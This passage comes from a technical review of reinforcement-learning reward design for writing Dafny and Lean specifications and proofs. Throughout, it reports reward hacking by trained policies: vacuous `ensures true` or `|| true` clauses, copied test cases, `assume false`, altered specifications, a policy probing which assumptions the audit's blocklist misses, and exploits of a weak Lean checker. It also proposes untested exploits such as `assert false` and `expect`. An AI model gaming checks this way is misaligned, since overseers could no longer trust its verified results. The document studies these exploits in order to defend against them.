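The team's examples show how the policy weakened its output. It left out clauses that Dafny might fail to prove and filled the space with clauses that are always true. One constructor for a game board received `ensures 500 <= 5000` and `ensures "abc" == "abc"`, among a dozen others. A method that converts arithmetic expressions received a condition on every element of its result that ended in `|| true`. (The paper also lists as trivially true a clause asserting `u+v != u+v`, which is false, so the board example shouldn't verify as printed.)

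Another example is a method that looks for the letter p in a grid and returns its position. The policy trained on verification guaranteed only that both coordinates lie between −1 and the edge of the grid. The policy trained with the subset reward described two cases: if both coordinates are −1, the grid contains no p, and if neither is −1, the cell at that position contains p. The paper calls this strictly stronger than the reference. As printed, though, it allows an answer such as (−1, 3), where only one coordinate is −1. The reference excludes that answer, so Dafny should have refused to prove the second implication.

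The reference also limits what the policy can learn from the reward. The reward is all or nothing, so once a specification implies the reference, improving it further does not increase the reward. A useful specification can also get no subset reward. For example, if the reference requires only that the result be sorted, and the policy's specification requires only that it be a rearrangement of the input, neither implies the other.

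One variant dropped the verification reward and kept the syntax and subset rewards. Its specifications verified somewhat less often than the main model's but more often than the fine-tuned model's, and a similar share of them were strong. For more than 17% of programs, at least one of the variant's 128 attempts contained a postcondition that added something to everything the fine-tuned model had written in 128 attempts, compared with about 8% for the main model.

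The team's main runs included a bonus for randomness to keep the policy exploring. The policy increased its bonus partly by writing extra text after the finished program, in about 80% of outputs compared with 1% before. The extra text did not harm the specifications, but it is the same kind of failure, because the bonus was meant to encourage varied specifications and also rewarded varied junk.

On 300 harder programs made by chaining several functions, the 14B model's verification rate rose from 8.3% after fine-tuning to 14.0%, and its share of strong specifications rose from 4.7% to 7.7%.

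### Counting the wrong outputs that a specification rejects

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) replaced the reference with negative tests. Each test pairs an input with an output that the program never produces for it. The share of these tests that a specification rejects measures its completeness, or how tightly it describes the program's behavior.

The team builds the tests before training. A language model proposes about five inputs for a method, the program runs on each to find the true output, and the model then suggests about three plausible wrong ones. Next, a script turns the specification into a function that returns true or false:

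```
predicate SpecCheck(x: int, y: int)
{ Pre(x) ==> Post(x, y) }
```

A test passes if `SpecCheck` is false for the wrong output. Because `SpecCheck` is an implication, it is always true for inputs outside the precondition, so a specification also loses points for excluding inputs that the program handles.

The tests for the paper's array-maximum method include four wrong outputs: 14 (the sum), 100 and 3 for the array [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], and 99 for the empty array. The weak specification discussed earlier excludes empty arrays and accepts any result at least as large as every element, so it rejects only the 3 and scores 0.25. A specification that also requires the result to be in the array, and covers the empty case, scores 1.

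The reward adds up over four stages: 0.05 if a script can extract a Dafny file from the output, 0.15 if the file compiles, 0.30 if it verifies, and 0.50 times the share of tests rejected. Output that fails one stage gets nothing from later ones. The weak specification therefore scores 0.625 and the complete one scores 1.

One safeguard sets the whole reward to zero if the output contains `assume` or changes the program. Another does the same for vacuous clauses such as `ensures true` and `requires false`.

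Without the penalty for vacuous clauses, a vacuous specification would earn 0.50 because it verifies, even though it rejects no tests. A serious attempt that compiles but fails to verify earns only 0.20. Huang and colleagues worried that the policy would settle on empty specifications and need many updates to return to useful ones.

GRPO amplifies the gap of 0.30. Suppose one output in a group of eight is vacuous and the other seven are serious attempts that don't verify. Without the penalty, the vacuous output gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a lone perfect answer among seven failures. The penalty changes that advantage to −2.65 and gives each serious attempt 0.38. A filter that recognized only the two clauses named in the paper would still miss `|| true`, and *Re:Form* shows that policies write such clauses.

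For the ablation, the team retrained the 1.5B model without one component of the reward. The figures are averages over eight attempts per program on DafnyComp-Spec, a set of 232 long programs from contest problems.

| Training | Outputs that verify | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 4.42% | 22.24% |
| Without negative tests | below 4.42% | 19.11% |
| Without the verification stage | below 1.72% | 29.42% |
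| Fine-tuning only | 1.72% | 17.80% |

Without negative tests, the specifications rejected fewer wrong outputs, but still more than they did after fine-tuning alone. They did not collapse into empty specifications, possibly because vacuous clauses still earned zero reward.

Without the verification stage, the policy's specifications rejected the most wrong outputs but verified less often than the fine-tuned model's. This is the opposite problem from `ensures true`, which accepts every output. A specification can reject wrong outputs by also rejecting correct ones, and `ensures false` would reject every output. At 29%, the policy was far from that extreme, but it was moving toward specifications that the program doesn't satisfy.

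The ablation also shows a weakness in the completeness score, which evidently includes specifications that don't verify. In the run with the full reward, 4.42% of outputs verify, so they contribute at most 4.42 points to the score of 22.24, even if each one rejects every test. At least four fifths of the score comes from specifications that Dafny couldn't prove, which may be false, or true but missing a loop invariant. A higher score is therefore convincing only when the verification rate also rises.

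Both rates rise in the main comparison. The team started from the fine-tuned models that Yan and colleagues released and compared their reward with a version of the *Re:Form* reward, which replaces the last stage with a pass-or-fail comparison to the reference. The table gives the share of wrong outputs rejected on DafnyComp-Spec.

| Model size | Fine-tuning only | *Re:Form*-style reward | *SpecRL* reward |
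|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 16.73% | 16.96% | 18.99% |
| 1.5B | 17.80% | 19.51% | 22.24% |
| 3B | 17.14% | 17.82% | 22.69% |
| 7B | 18.15% | 17.58% | 24.30% |

With the 7B model, about 5.4% of outputs verified after fine-tuning, 7.8% with the reference-based reward and 10.4% with negative tests. Huang and colleagues attribute these differences to programs with several methods, where a vague specification for one method can stop Dafny from verifying the methods that call it. The *SpecRL* policy also wrote specifications at least as strong as the reference more often than the policy trained with the reference-based reward (5.87% against 3.02%), even though that reward uses exactly this criterion. This result is the paper's best evidence for the graded reward, because it doesn't depend on the team's own kind of test.

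The two rewards diverge on `findItem`, a method that returns true if a list contains an item with a given name. The reference specification requires only that a result of true be correct, so a method that always returned false would satisfy it. This specification rejects 2 of 8 tests. The *Re:Form*-style policy added that the result must be true if the first item matches. The resulting specification implies the reference and already earns the full reward, but it rejects only 5 of the 8 tests. The *SpecRL* policy kept gaining reward for rejecting more tests and ended with a specification that covers every position in the list and rejects all 8.

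A full score means only that the specification rejects about a dozen chosen errors. The tests also count whatever the program does as correct, so if the program contains a bug, the best-scoring specification describes the bug. The specification also has to be executable, which rules out conditions that a computer can prove but not run, such as a statement about all integers. Checking the tests with the verifier instead would cover these conditions, but it took eight times as long. Of 15,906 valid programs translated from Python, 4,663 ended up with a usable set of tests. Some of the others dropped out because they had such conditions, but most did because the pipeline couldn't isolate a suitable method.

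### Making Lean specifications executable

*AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) deals with that limitation by having the policy write each postcondition twice. The declarative version states what makes an output correct, in whatever terms are clearest, and the executable version expresses the same condition as a function that Lean can run. The policy is given an English description of a programming problem but no program, so the specification has to capture what the problem asks for.

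One problem gives a list of non-negative integers and a positive integer $k$, and asks whether some stretch of at least two neighboring elements adds up to a multiple of $k$. The declarative version, condensed here, says just that:

```
def spec (nums : List Int) (k : Nat) (result : Bool) : Prop :=
  result = true ↔ ∃ (i j : Nat) (n : Int),
    i + 2 ≤ j ∧ j ≤ nums.length ∧
    ((nums.drop i).take (j - i)).sum = n * k
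```

Lean can't run this as it stands, because `∃` ranges over infinitely many numbers. The executable version searches only positions within the list and replaces the unknown multiplier `n` with a divisibility test. Each test is then a single line, and compilation fails if the expression is false:

```
#guard check [23, 2, 4, 6, 7] 6 true
#guard !(check [23, 2, 4, 6, 7] 6 false)
```

Here 2 + 4 = 6, so the correct output is true and the wrong output is false. Each problem normally has twelve such tests for the specification: three valid and three invalid inputs for the precondition, and three correct and three wrong outputs for the postcondition. The team sets these tests in advance. Correct outputs come from a reference solution, and a proposed wrong output is used only if that solution returns something different.

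The file also contains a theorem stating that the two postconditions agree on every valid input. During training its proof is left as `sorry`, because proving it for every output would be too slow. A policy could therefore pair a sound executable postcondition with a worthless declarative one without the tests detecting it, since only language-model judges read the declarative version.

#### The reward and what the policy wrote

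Each output gets the value of the first stage it fails, or 1 if it passes them all. The table gives these values and the share of training outputs with each outcome. It covers specification writing and repair, with 251,232 outputs from a 27-billion-parameter model and 224,528 from a 9-billion-parameter one.

| Outcome | Reward | 27B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed, or no code | 0 | 0.30% | 1.70% |
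| Hard-codes or copies the test cases | 0 | 0.17% | 0.08% |
| Returns a faulty specification unchanged in a repair task | 0 | 0.36% | 0.67% |
| Too few real tests | 0.1 | 0.61% | 0.52% |
| Does not compile | 0.1 | 29.16% | 38.70% |
| Changes the given test cases | 0.1 | 0.96% | 0.68% |
| Fails a test | 0.2 | 17.01% | 18.12% |
| Computes the answer instead of specifying it | 0.1 | 7.67% | 8.46% |
| A judge gives no verdict | 0.3 | 0.00% | 0.02% |
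| Judges find another fault | 0.4 | 17.18% | 10.95% |
| Correct, but lists candidates instead of stating a condition | 0.4 | 1.89% | 2.14% |
| Passes every stage | 1 | 24.68% | 17.96% |

Several of these rules prevent reward hacking. The policy writes the test lines itself, so it could add `#guard true`, which always passes. A test therefore counts only if it calls something the policy has defined. Output counts as failing to compile if it contains `admit`, a new axiom, `native_decide` (a tactic that relies on compiled code instead of Lean's kernel), or `sorry` outside the two theorem statements. A test that can't run also counts as a compilation failure, because it would otherwise earn the 0.2 meant for a test that ran and failed. The policy also gets 0 if it narrows the precondition just enough to exclude a test input.

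The shortcuts that the table lists separately, from hard-coding to changed tests, make up about 2% of the outputs. They might have been more common if they had been rewarded. The table doesn't separate placeholders and axioms from ordinary compilation failures, so it gives no rate for them.

By far the most common unwanted strategy was to write an algorithm for the answer and present it as a specification. Wang and colleagues call such a specification tautological, because a program that uses the same algorithm satisfies it automatically. It can pass every test, but verifying a program against it only compares two algorithms, which could both contain the same mistake. It therefore receives a reward of 0.1, less than a genuine attempt that fails a test.

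#### Partial credit compared with pass or fail

The fine-tuned models pass every check on only 10.1% (9B) and 18.7% (27B) of first attempts, so a reward given only for passing every check would leave many groups with no success and no update. The team estimated the effect by rescoring outputs from the finished training runs. Under this pass-or-fail reward, 50.9% of the 9B model's groups and 59.4% of the 27B model's groups contain different rewards and so produce an update. Under the graded reward, the figures are 91.3% and 91.6%.

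No model was trained on the pass-or-fail reward, so the comparison shows how often each reward produces an update but not which one leads to a better policy. An update can also make the policy worse, because in a group where nothing passes, partial credit reinforces the failed attempt that scores highest.

Rescoring also showed how much the exact reward values matter. With a reward of 0.3 instead of 0.1, specifications that compute the answer would have had a positive advantage in groups where no output got full marks. Repairs that altered the given tests had a positive advantage in 0.8% of cases at a reward of 0.1, and would have had one in 58.3% of cases at 0.2. These figures come from rescoring the same outputs, but a policy trained with the higher reward would have produced more such shortcuts.

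The team also scaled advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group, which makes partial credit safer. In a group of sixteen where fifteen outputs score 0.1, ordinary GRPO gives the remaining output an advantage of 3.87 whether it scores 0.4 or 1. With batch scaling, the advantage for a score of 1 is three times the advantage for a score of 0.4.

#### Training without the judges or without the tests

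The ablations started from the fine-tuned 9B model and measured first-attempt success on 300 held-out problems.

Without judges, any output that passed the tests earned the maximum reward. At first the policy learned faster this way, solving 35.8% of the problems after about 3,000 training prompts, compared with about 4,200 to reach the same level with the judges. Its success rate then fell to 20.0%, while the training system was accepting 84.7% of its specifications. The policy had learned to restate the given test cases as the specification. The share of specifications classed as tautological rose from 1.9% at step 50 to 58.8% at step 150. If the team had stopped at step 100, the judges would have appeared to be holding the policy back.

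This exploit was possible because the prompt contains the test cases, including the wrong outputs. In *SpecRL*, the policy is given only the program, so it can't copy the tests. Wang and colleagues did not train with hidden tests, so it isn't known whether hiding them would make the judges less important.

When the reward did not include running the tests, the policy still improved, but more slowly. After about 4,100 prompts it solved 24.3%, compared with 34.9% with the full reward. The gap was much smaller on Verina, an outside benchmark of 189 problems with expert-written reference specifications, where the two policies scored 65.1% and 67.3% without test cases in the prompt. The same policies also learned to write programs, and running the tests mattered much more for that task. They scored 34.4% on the held-out problems without it and 65.0% with it. Judges are apparently better at assessing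 specifications by reading them than at assessing algorithms that way.

The ablation removed positive and negative tests together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the negative tests. When much larger models wrote the original dataset, the negative tests caught very few faulty specifications. Of 3,195 executable postconditions, 4 failed only because they accepted a wrong output. Of 3,276 preconditions, 8 failed only because they accepted an invalid input, and most of those inputs turned out to be valid. Unlike the 1.5B *SpecRL* policy, these models had also seen the tests in their prompts. The policy's specifications became measurably weaker without negative tests in the reward.

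#### Gains and remaining errors

With fine-tuning alone, the 9B model solved 10.1% of the held-out problems at the first attempt and the 27B model solved 18.7%. Reinforcement learning raised these shares to 58.6% and 65.7%. The fine-tuned 27B model solved 85.7% with 256 attempts per problem, less than the 88.2% it solved with eight attempts after reinforcement learning.

These scores use the same kinds of tests and judges as the reward, so Verina, which scores specifications against expert ones, is a better check for exploitation. Without test cases in the prompt, the fully trained 9B model scored 73.7% on Verina, up from 34.9% after fine-tuning. This rise of 39 points is a more reliable measure of the gain than the rise from 37.3% to 87.0% that the paper cites, which was measured with test cases in the prompt. The policy trained without judges, which had learned to copy test cases, scored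 88.4% when the prompt included them and 52.0% when it did not.

The team then checked whether the trained policies had exploited the gap between the declarative and executable postconditions. They proved that the two versions agree for 99.2% of the accepted outputs, so the policies rarely, if ever, paired a worthless declarative postcondition with a sound executable one. In the original dataset, attempts to prove agreement had exposed errors in 31 of 3,037 problems, all of which had passed both the tests and the judges. In 19 of the 31, the error was in the declarative version, which the tests don't run.

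Two equivalent versions of a specification can both be wrong, because an equivalence proof can't catch a misreading of the problem that they share. Experts reviewed the 300 held-out problems, which the larger models had written, and found errors in 21, 9 of which involved such a shared misreading.

Two of the authors also reviewed 100 accepted outputs from the trained policies and found 90 correct. All the errors were in the precondition. The equivalence theorem assumes the precondition, and the reward tests it with only about three valid and three invalid inputs.

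### Safeguards with and without an ablation

The three studies include many more safeguards than they test. Rescoring old outputs tests a safeguard less fully than an ablation does, because it shows which behavior a reward would favor but not what a policy would learn from it.

| Safeguard | Study | Evidence that it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a reference | Yan and colleagues | Training without it, at five model sizes |
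| Negative tests | Huang and colleagues | Training without them, at 1.5B |
| Verification stage | Huang and colleagues | Training without it, at 1.5B |
| Judges | Wang and colleagues | Training without them, at 9B |
| Running the tests | Wang and colleagues | Training without it, at 9B |
| Low reward for computing the answer or changing tests | Wang and colleagues | Rescoring only |
| Zero reward for `assume` or altered code | Huang and colleagues | None |
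| Zero reward for vacuous clauses | Huang and colleagues | None |
| Ban on placeholders, new axioms and `native_decide` | Wang and colleagues | None |
| Tests must call the policy's own definitions | Wang and colleagues | None |
| Zero reward for hard-coded answers or unchanged repairs | Wang and colleagues | None |

An ablation would add little for some of the untested rules. A Dafny program containing `assume false` can verify against any specification, so allowing that statement would be reckless even if no policy had yet exploited it. These rules are also easy to enforce and rarely reject legitimate programs.

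It is less clear whether the penalty for vacuous clauses is needed, because negative tests already reward stronger specifications and the two may overlap. The closest evidence comes from *Re:Form*, whose verification-only runs had neither safeguard and produced clauses like `500 <= 5000`. Separating the two effects would require training with negative tests but without the penalty, starting from a model weak enough that most of its serious attempts fail to verify.

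## Experiments on writing code and proofs for a fixed specification

When a task supplies the specification, the policy can't earn a reward by writing an empty one, but it can still edit the specification or tell the verifier to accept a claim without proof. A pass-or-fail result also gives little guidance on hard tasks, because a program one step short of a proof scores the same as one that doesn't compile. Ma and colleagues address these problems with partial credit for partial proofs and an audit that can override the verifier's result.

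### Repairing proofs and writing programs

Both tasks start from a verified program with some parts removed. In annotation repair, the policy receives a correct program and its specification and writes the missing proof annotations, such as loop invariants. In code generation, it receives only the specification and declarations and writes both the program and the proof.

Most of the experiments use DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs that yields 782 repair tasks and 750 generation tasks. The others use SWE-Proof, which describes the behavior required by 500 real fixes to Python projects in a form that Nagini, a Python verifier, can check. The median specification is 16 lines in DafnyBench and 117 in SWE-Proof.

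The policy has up to 20 turns per task. It can run the verifier, read the errors, execute the program, run the audit on its own work and submit any number of times within those turns. Training uses the score of its best submission. Code generation also uses a helper, a copy of the model that the team trained on annotation repair and then froze. The helper rewrites the annotations of every submission, and the better of the two versions counts.

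### The obligation ratio

When a proof fails, the verifier lists the obligations it could not prove. Ma and colleagues sort these into five categories and compute what they call the obligation ratio:

$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, r_c}{\sum_c w_c}, \qquad r_c = \frac{\max(0,\ N_c - e_c)}{N_c}$$

Here $N_c$ is the number of obligations of category $c$ in the task, $e_c$ is the number of failures the verifier reports in that category, and $w_c$ is a weight. The sums include only the categories present in the task.

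| Task | Postconditions | Preconditions | Safety | Loop invariants | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Annotation repair | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

Safety covers errors such as reading past the end of an array. Suppose a generation task has three postconditions and two safety obligations. A safe program that proves two postconditions gets a ratio of 0.78, and a safe program that proves none gets 0.33. With equal weights for safety and postconditions, they would get 0.83 and 0.50. The team reports that under equal weights, a program with trivial invariants and no proof of the postcondition scored about as well as one that proved the postcondition for a simple case.

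Before the policy starts, the system counts the obligations by running the verifier on the incomplete program that the task supplies. If it counted them in the submitted program instead, the policy could raise its score by adding trivial obligations. For example, adding eight loop invariants that are just `true` to a program with one proved obligation and one unproved would raise its score from 50% to 90%. With a fixed total, adding those invariants does not raise the score.

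### Hidden probes

A specification doesn't list the intermediate facts that a proof needs. In annotation repair, Ma and colleagues take these facts from a reference proof and use them as hidden probes, which are extra proof obligations that are not shown to the policy. The system inserts each reference annotation at its original place in the submitted program, and the verifier checks whether the policy's own annotations are enough to prove it.

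The way it inserts them matters. Take the array search `Find` again, and suppose the policy has written only a bound on the index:

```
while i < a.Length
  invariant 0 <= i <= a.Length
{
  if a[i] == x { return; }
  i := i + 1;
}
```

The reference proof also has an invariant that no element before position `i` equals `x`. If the system added this as another loop invariant, Dafny would check that it holds before the first iteration and that each iteration preserves it, assuming it held when that iteration began. Both checks would succeed, so the probe would pass even though the policy's annotations don't establish the invariant. The added invariant would also help Dafny prove the postcondition, which would raise the rest of the score.

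The system therefore inserts the fact as an isolated assertion at the top of the loop. Dafny can then use only the policy's own invariant, so the probe correctly fails. The team tested both methods on programs annotated only with empty invariants. These programs passed most of the probes when they were inserted as invariants, but only about a third as many when the probes were inserted as assertions.

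About two thirds of the reference annotations in DafnyBench follow from the program and specification alone. The system drops these as probes, since a model would get credit for them without doing any work. Most repair tasks then have no probes left, so the probes mainly affect the harder tasks.

### The integrity audit

The audit has two parts, which both run on every submission. One compares the submitted program's specification with the original, clause by clause. It compares parsed content, so it accepts changes to comments, spacing or the order of independent clauses, but rejects a weaker postcondition or an added precondition. In annotation repair, it also compares the executable code. This comparison is a positive check, because the correct answer is known and anything else fails. *DafnyPro* (2026), a system for adding annotations to Dafny programs, uses a similar check. It strips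 the annotations from the output and requires the rest to be identical to the original program, because the looser checkers in earlier work missed some changes.

The other part of the audit looks for constructs that make the verifier accept a claim without proof, such as `assume`, axioms, lemmas without proofs, and directives that exclude code from verification. It allows any that were already in the task. The check relies on a list of these constructs, which can be incomplete. For example, Dafny's `expect` statement makes the verifier take a condition as true and tests it only when the program runs. If the list omitted `expect`, a policy could use it to get any claim past the verifier without proving it.

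The comparison of specifications may also have a gap in code generation. For this task, Ma and colleagues remove the body of every function and method, and their audit compares headers, contracts and type declarations. If a postcondition is `Sorted(a)` and the policy has to write the body of `Sorted`, neither part of the audit, as they describe it, would stop the policy from defining `Sorted` as always true. How often this could matter depends on how many of the specifications call functions whose bodies the policy writes.

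### Five outcomes and their scores

The score combines the obligation ratio with the audit's findings:

$$s = \Omega - 1\cdot[\text{specification altered}] - 3\cdot[\text{proof assumed}] + 2\cdot[\text{verified, audit passed}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The paper's formula withholds the bonus only for assumed proofs, but the text and a logged example show it being withheld for altered specifications too.

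| Outcome | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Full proof | 1 + 2 | 3 |
| Honest partial proof | Ω | 0 to 1 |
| Altered specification | Ω − 1 | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | Fixed | −1.5 |
| Assumed proof | Ω − 3, or Ω − 4 if the specification is also altered | −2 or less |

In annotation repair, a full proof can score slightly below 3 if it takes a different route from the reference proof and leaves some probes unproved. It still scores at least 2, and the gap between that and the best partial proof's score rewards the policy for completing the proof. Without that gap, a policy could learn to prove only the easy obligations.

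An honest attempt never scores below one that alters the specification, even when the altered program verifies. In one logged episode, the policy submitted an almost empty file. Dafny accepted it because a file with no claims leaves nothing to prove. The obligation ratio was 0.4, so the score was −0.6. With the bonus and no audit, the score would have been 2.4, more than any honest partial proof can receive.

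The reward penalizes not submitting because most early attempts score close to zero. If not submitting also scored zero, the policy would have little reason to try, and Ma and colleagues report that the share of episodes without a submission then rises over the first twenty steps. They say that not submitting ranks above any dishonest attempt, but altering the specification scores higher than not submitting. This is probably harmless, since an honest attempt that proves nothing still scores zero.

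A policy that can't find a proof scores higher by submitting nothing than by submitting an assumed proof. The large penalty for an assumed proof also changes the advantages GRPO gives the other attempts in the group. If four attempts score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the three weaker ones each have an advantage of −0.58. If one of those three is instead an assumed proof that scores −3, the two remaining at 0.5 each have an advantage of +0.47. The update then mostly trains the policy to avoid cheating and does less to separate good partial proofs from mediocre ones.

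This effect was stronger with a different algorithm, which trains a second model to predict the score. That model learned to predict the penalties, which are easy to detect from a program's surface features, at the expense of the obligation ratio. Training reward rose while the share of held-out tasks solved fell.

The penalties are also weaker in practice than the table suggests, because only the best submission counts. After receiving −0.6, the policy restored the original program, added a correct invariant and finished with a reward of 3. The failed shortcut used up one turn. A policy could therefore try a suspicious construct, check whether the audit flags it, and submit an honest version if it does.

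### Partial credit for wrong programs

The obligation ratio measures progress imperfectly. In one generation task, the program must find two positions in an unsorted array whose elements add up to a target. The policy's first program moved inward from both ends, which works only if the array is sorted. It scored 1, the maximum without full verification. Two turns later, the policy wrote a correct search with an incomplete proof, which scored 0.67.

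The wrong program scored higher because Dafny assumes a loop's invariants when it checks other obligations, even invariants it has failed to prove. All the postconditions followed from this program's false invariants. Dafny reported four invariant errors, but the task supplied no loop, so its fixed total contained no invariant obligations and the errors did not lower the score. In this case the helper completed the proof of the correct program, and the episode scored 3.

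A similar thing happened in a repair task where the successive scores were 0.33, 0.67, 1 and 3. Ma and colleagues present this as steady progress that a pass-or-fail reward would have missed. But the policy got from 0.67 to 1 by asserting the fact it needed. Dafny couldn't prove the assertion but assumed it when checking the postcondition, so the error moved from a category that affects the score to one that doesn't. Training uses only the best submission, so the three earlier scores had no effect on this episode's reward, though partial credit does matter for episodes that never reach a full proof.

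In another attempt at the same task, the policy made 18 submissions without finding the proof and ended with a score of 1. Two of the 18 contained a line that Dafny rejected as malformed. They also scored 1, although the stated rule gives a ratio of 0 to any program that doesn't compile.

These examples suggest an exploit in which a policy writes `assert false` at the start of every method. Dafny would report that it can't prove the assertion, but everything after it would follow from it, so the ratio would probably be 1. The audit would not flag the assertion, because the verifier has to prove it. In a group where no attempt verifies, this output would get the largest advantage. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* reports a comparable problem, in which partial credit for code that builds encouraged code that builds but does not verify.

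The runs by Ma and colleagues show no sign that the partial-credit exploit spread. The training reward and the share of held-out tasks that were fully verified rose together, whereas the exploit would have raised only the reward.

### Partial credit compared with pass or fail

The team trained a 35-billion-parameter model on DafnyBench with three kinds of training signal. The table gives the share of held-out tasks whose final program passed both the verifier and the audit.

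| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Fine-tuning on reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Graded reward | 76.7% | 93.5% |

Fine-tuning made the model worse at both tasks. It trained the model to write a finished answer in one turn, which gave it no practice in responding to errors, whereas the test allows up to 20 turns of trial and correction.

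The pass-or-fail run used the same model, data, number of steps and audit as the graded run, but gave a reward of 1 for a verified program that passed the audit and 0 for anything else. The two rewards differ by two tasks out of 129 on annotation repair, too few to favor either, and by 28 out of 124 on code generation. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the team chose each run's best checkpoint using the same held-out tasks it was scored on, which inflates all the results somewhat. Neither chance variation between runs nor this choice of checkpoints easily explains a difference of 28 tasks.

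It's less clear which part of the graded reward made the difference. Ma and colleagues point to groups in which every attempt fails, since a pass-or-fail reward produces no update from them. But the untrained model solves about two thirds of the tasks in both columns, so such groups should be about as common in repair, where the graded reward hardly helped. The rewards also differ in other ways. For example, pass-or-fail scores an altered specification the same as an honest failure, so training doesn't discourage it any more strongly. The 22.5-point gain is therefore an effect of the whole scoring scheme, not of partial credit alone.

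The runs also used different helpers, because the team trained the pass-or-fail run's helper with the pass-or-fail reward. This difference can't explain much of the gap, because the policy trained with the graded reward and no helper still solved 88.7% of the generation tasks, 17.7 points more than the pass-or-fail policy with its helper.

The trained model does better at code generation than at repair, even though repair asks only for the proof. One reason is that a policy that writes its own program can choose one that is easy to verify, while in a repair task it would have to prove whatever program it received. For example, in a logged task that asks for the square of a number, the policy implemented one method as `n * n`, which needs no loop and no invariant. Redefining functions used in the specification would also widen the difference, and reading a sample of the accepted programs would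 show whether policies did this.

A pass-or-fail reward should do worst when almost nothing verifies, as in SWE-Proof annotation repair, where the untrained model solves 3.1% of the tasks. If every task had that success rate, about 78% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success. Training with the graded reward raised the rate to 68.8%, which is good evidence that partial credit can get learning started. The team reports no pass-or-fail run on these tasks, so we don't know how well that reward would have worked.

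Even with partial credit from the graded reward, smaller models (1.7 to 14 billion parameters) never solved more than 3.4% of the SWE-Proof repair tasks and solved none by the end.

The 35-billion-parameter model also reached 100% on SWE-Proof code generation, up from 56.3%. All its SWE-Proof scores for the two tasks are multiples of 1/32, which doesn't fit the stated test set sizes of 58 and 109. The scores may come from a smaller sample, so the perfect score is less certain than it looks.

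Graded rewards do not always help. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025), which trains a model to prove theorems in Lean, compared a plain success-or-failure reward with three finer ones. A reward based on the number of proof steps brought slight gains. Rewards for using powerful automated steps, and for how efficiently each step changed the remaining goals, did slightly worse than the plain reward. These finer rewards depend on the style of a proof, while the obligation ratio is meant to measure how much of the task is done.

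### Results outside the training tasks

Ma and colleagues also tested the policy on verified versions of HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, where its gains should disappear if it had only learned quirks of DafnyBench. Its code generation score rose from 67.9% to 92.4% on the Dafny version, and from 17.2% to 36.6% on a Rust version, whose language and verifier were absent from training. Part of the improvement comes from better use of the environment, since the untrained model submitted nothing in 2% to 13% of episodes, while the trained model always submitted an answer. These tests use the same kind of audit as the training, so they can't reveal an exploit that the audit misses.

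A further experiment asked the policy to fix the actual Python project as well as write a verified model of the required behavior. The verifier checks only that model, so the reward for the fix came from the project's own tests. The policy never saw those tests, and the system discarded any edits to test files. A complete fix earned a bonus of 3 and full verification earned 2. The team chose unequal bonuses because the policy could already verify most of its programs before training, and with equal bonuses, differences in verification would have dominated the updates. The share of issues fixed rose from 59.6% to 72.5%.

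In the same experiment without the helper, verification rose from 84.4% to 89.9%, but the share of issues fixed showed no clear upward trend, so getting better at verifying a description of a fix doesn't by itself produce a better fix.

### How often the audit rejected submissions

At the start of training on DafnyBench, the audit rejected 10% to 45% of submissions, depending on model size. The rejection rate fell in every run, to near zero for the 35-billion-parameter model. On SWE-Proof code generation, the rate ended at 0.4%. The policy evidently learned to avoid what the audit penalizes.

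The initial rate overstates how often the models tried to cheat. In one episode, the audit rejected a submission because the policy had rewritten a `for` loop as an equivalent `while` loop. In another, the policy had pasted its own reasoning into the program file. Both edits break the rules of the task, but neither dishonestly makes the proof easier. In the experiment with real Python projects, no submission failed the check for assumed proofs.

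However, some shortcuts were deliberate. One DafnyBench task has a contract that no program can satisfy, because the required answer doesn't exist for some permitted inputs. The policy detected this and wrote `assume false`, which made Dafny accept everything. The obligation ratio was 1, and without an audit the score would have been 3. The policy also dropped a method header it was supposed to keep, so both penalties applied and the score was −3.

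In its next turn, the policy considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass the audit, noting that the list of forbidden constructs included `assume false` but not `assume` in general. It ran out of space before submitting anything. Checking against a list is weak because the audit's feedback identifies the rejected construct, and a policy that can submit repeatedly can look for one that the list omits.

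### Training with a weaker check

Ma and colleagues do not report a run without the audit, so their evidence that it is needed is indirect. The policy attempted shortcuts, the verifier accepted some of them, and the score would have rewarded them. The *SpecRL* ablations by Huang and colleagues leave the same question open.

The closest thing to an ablation happened by accident, during the training of the Lean prover *LongCat-Flash-Prover*. At first, the checker compared only the target theorem with the original, so the policy could add its own commands and definitions around it. Around step 80, the share of training proofs that passed surged. The Meituan team found that the policy was exploiting the incomplete check.

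The team then wrote a stricter check, which parses the whole file and looks for such additions, and resumed training from step 80. This produced two models with the same training up to step 80, one then trained to step 100 with the old reward and the other to step 96 with the new one. Each model wrote proofs for 1,024 training problems.

| Checks passed | Old reward, step 100 | Stricter reward, step 96 |
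|---|---|---|
| Compiles with a complete proof | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| Target theorem also unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| Stricter check also passed | 27.9% | 48.7% |

Under the old reward, the model appeared to prove nearly every theorem, but 71% of the proofs that passed the old checks failed the stricter one. Comparing the target theorem with the original caught almost none of these failures, because the model left the theorem unchanged and altered what surrounded it. Because of this exploit, the model also produced fewer valid proofs, 286 compared with 499 from the model trained with the stricter reward.

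The stricter reward did not remove the behavior completely. The repaired model still failed the new check on 29% of the proofs that passed the old ones. Its training had resumed from a point where the exploit was already spreading, and 16 more steps may have been too few to unlearn it.

This was not a planned experiment, and it used Lean proofs, so the rates may not carry over to Dafny programs. But the two branches differ mainly in how much of the file the reward checks. They show that a policy can learn to exploit a gap in an integrity check in most of its proofs within about twenty steps.

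## Training logs: rewards earned from badly stated tasks

A policy can leave the specification untouched, assume nothing, write a program that Dafny verifies, and still earn its reward for nothing, because the task came with a weak specification. The following example is from *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Max Tan's 2026 master's thesis at MIT. The task supplied everything except the body, which the policy wrote (the inputs and the precondition are left out here):

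```
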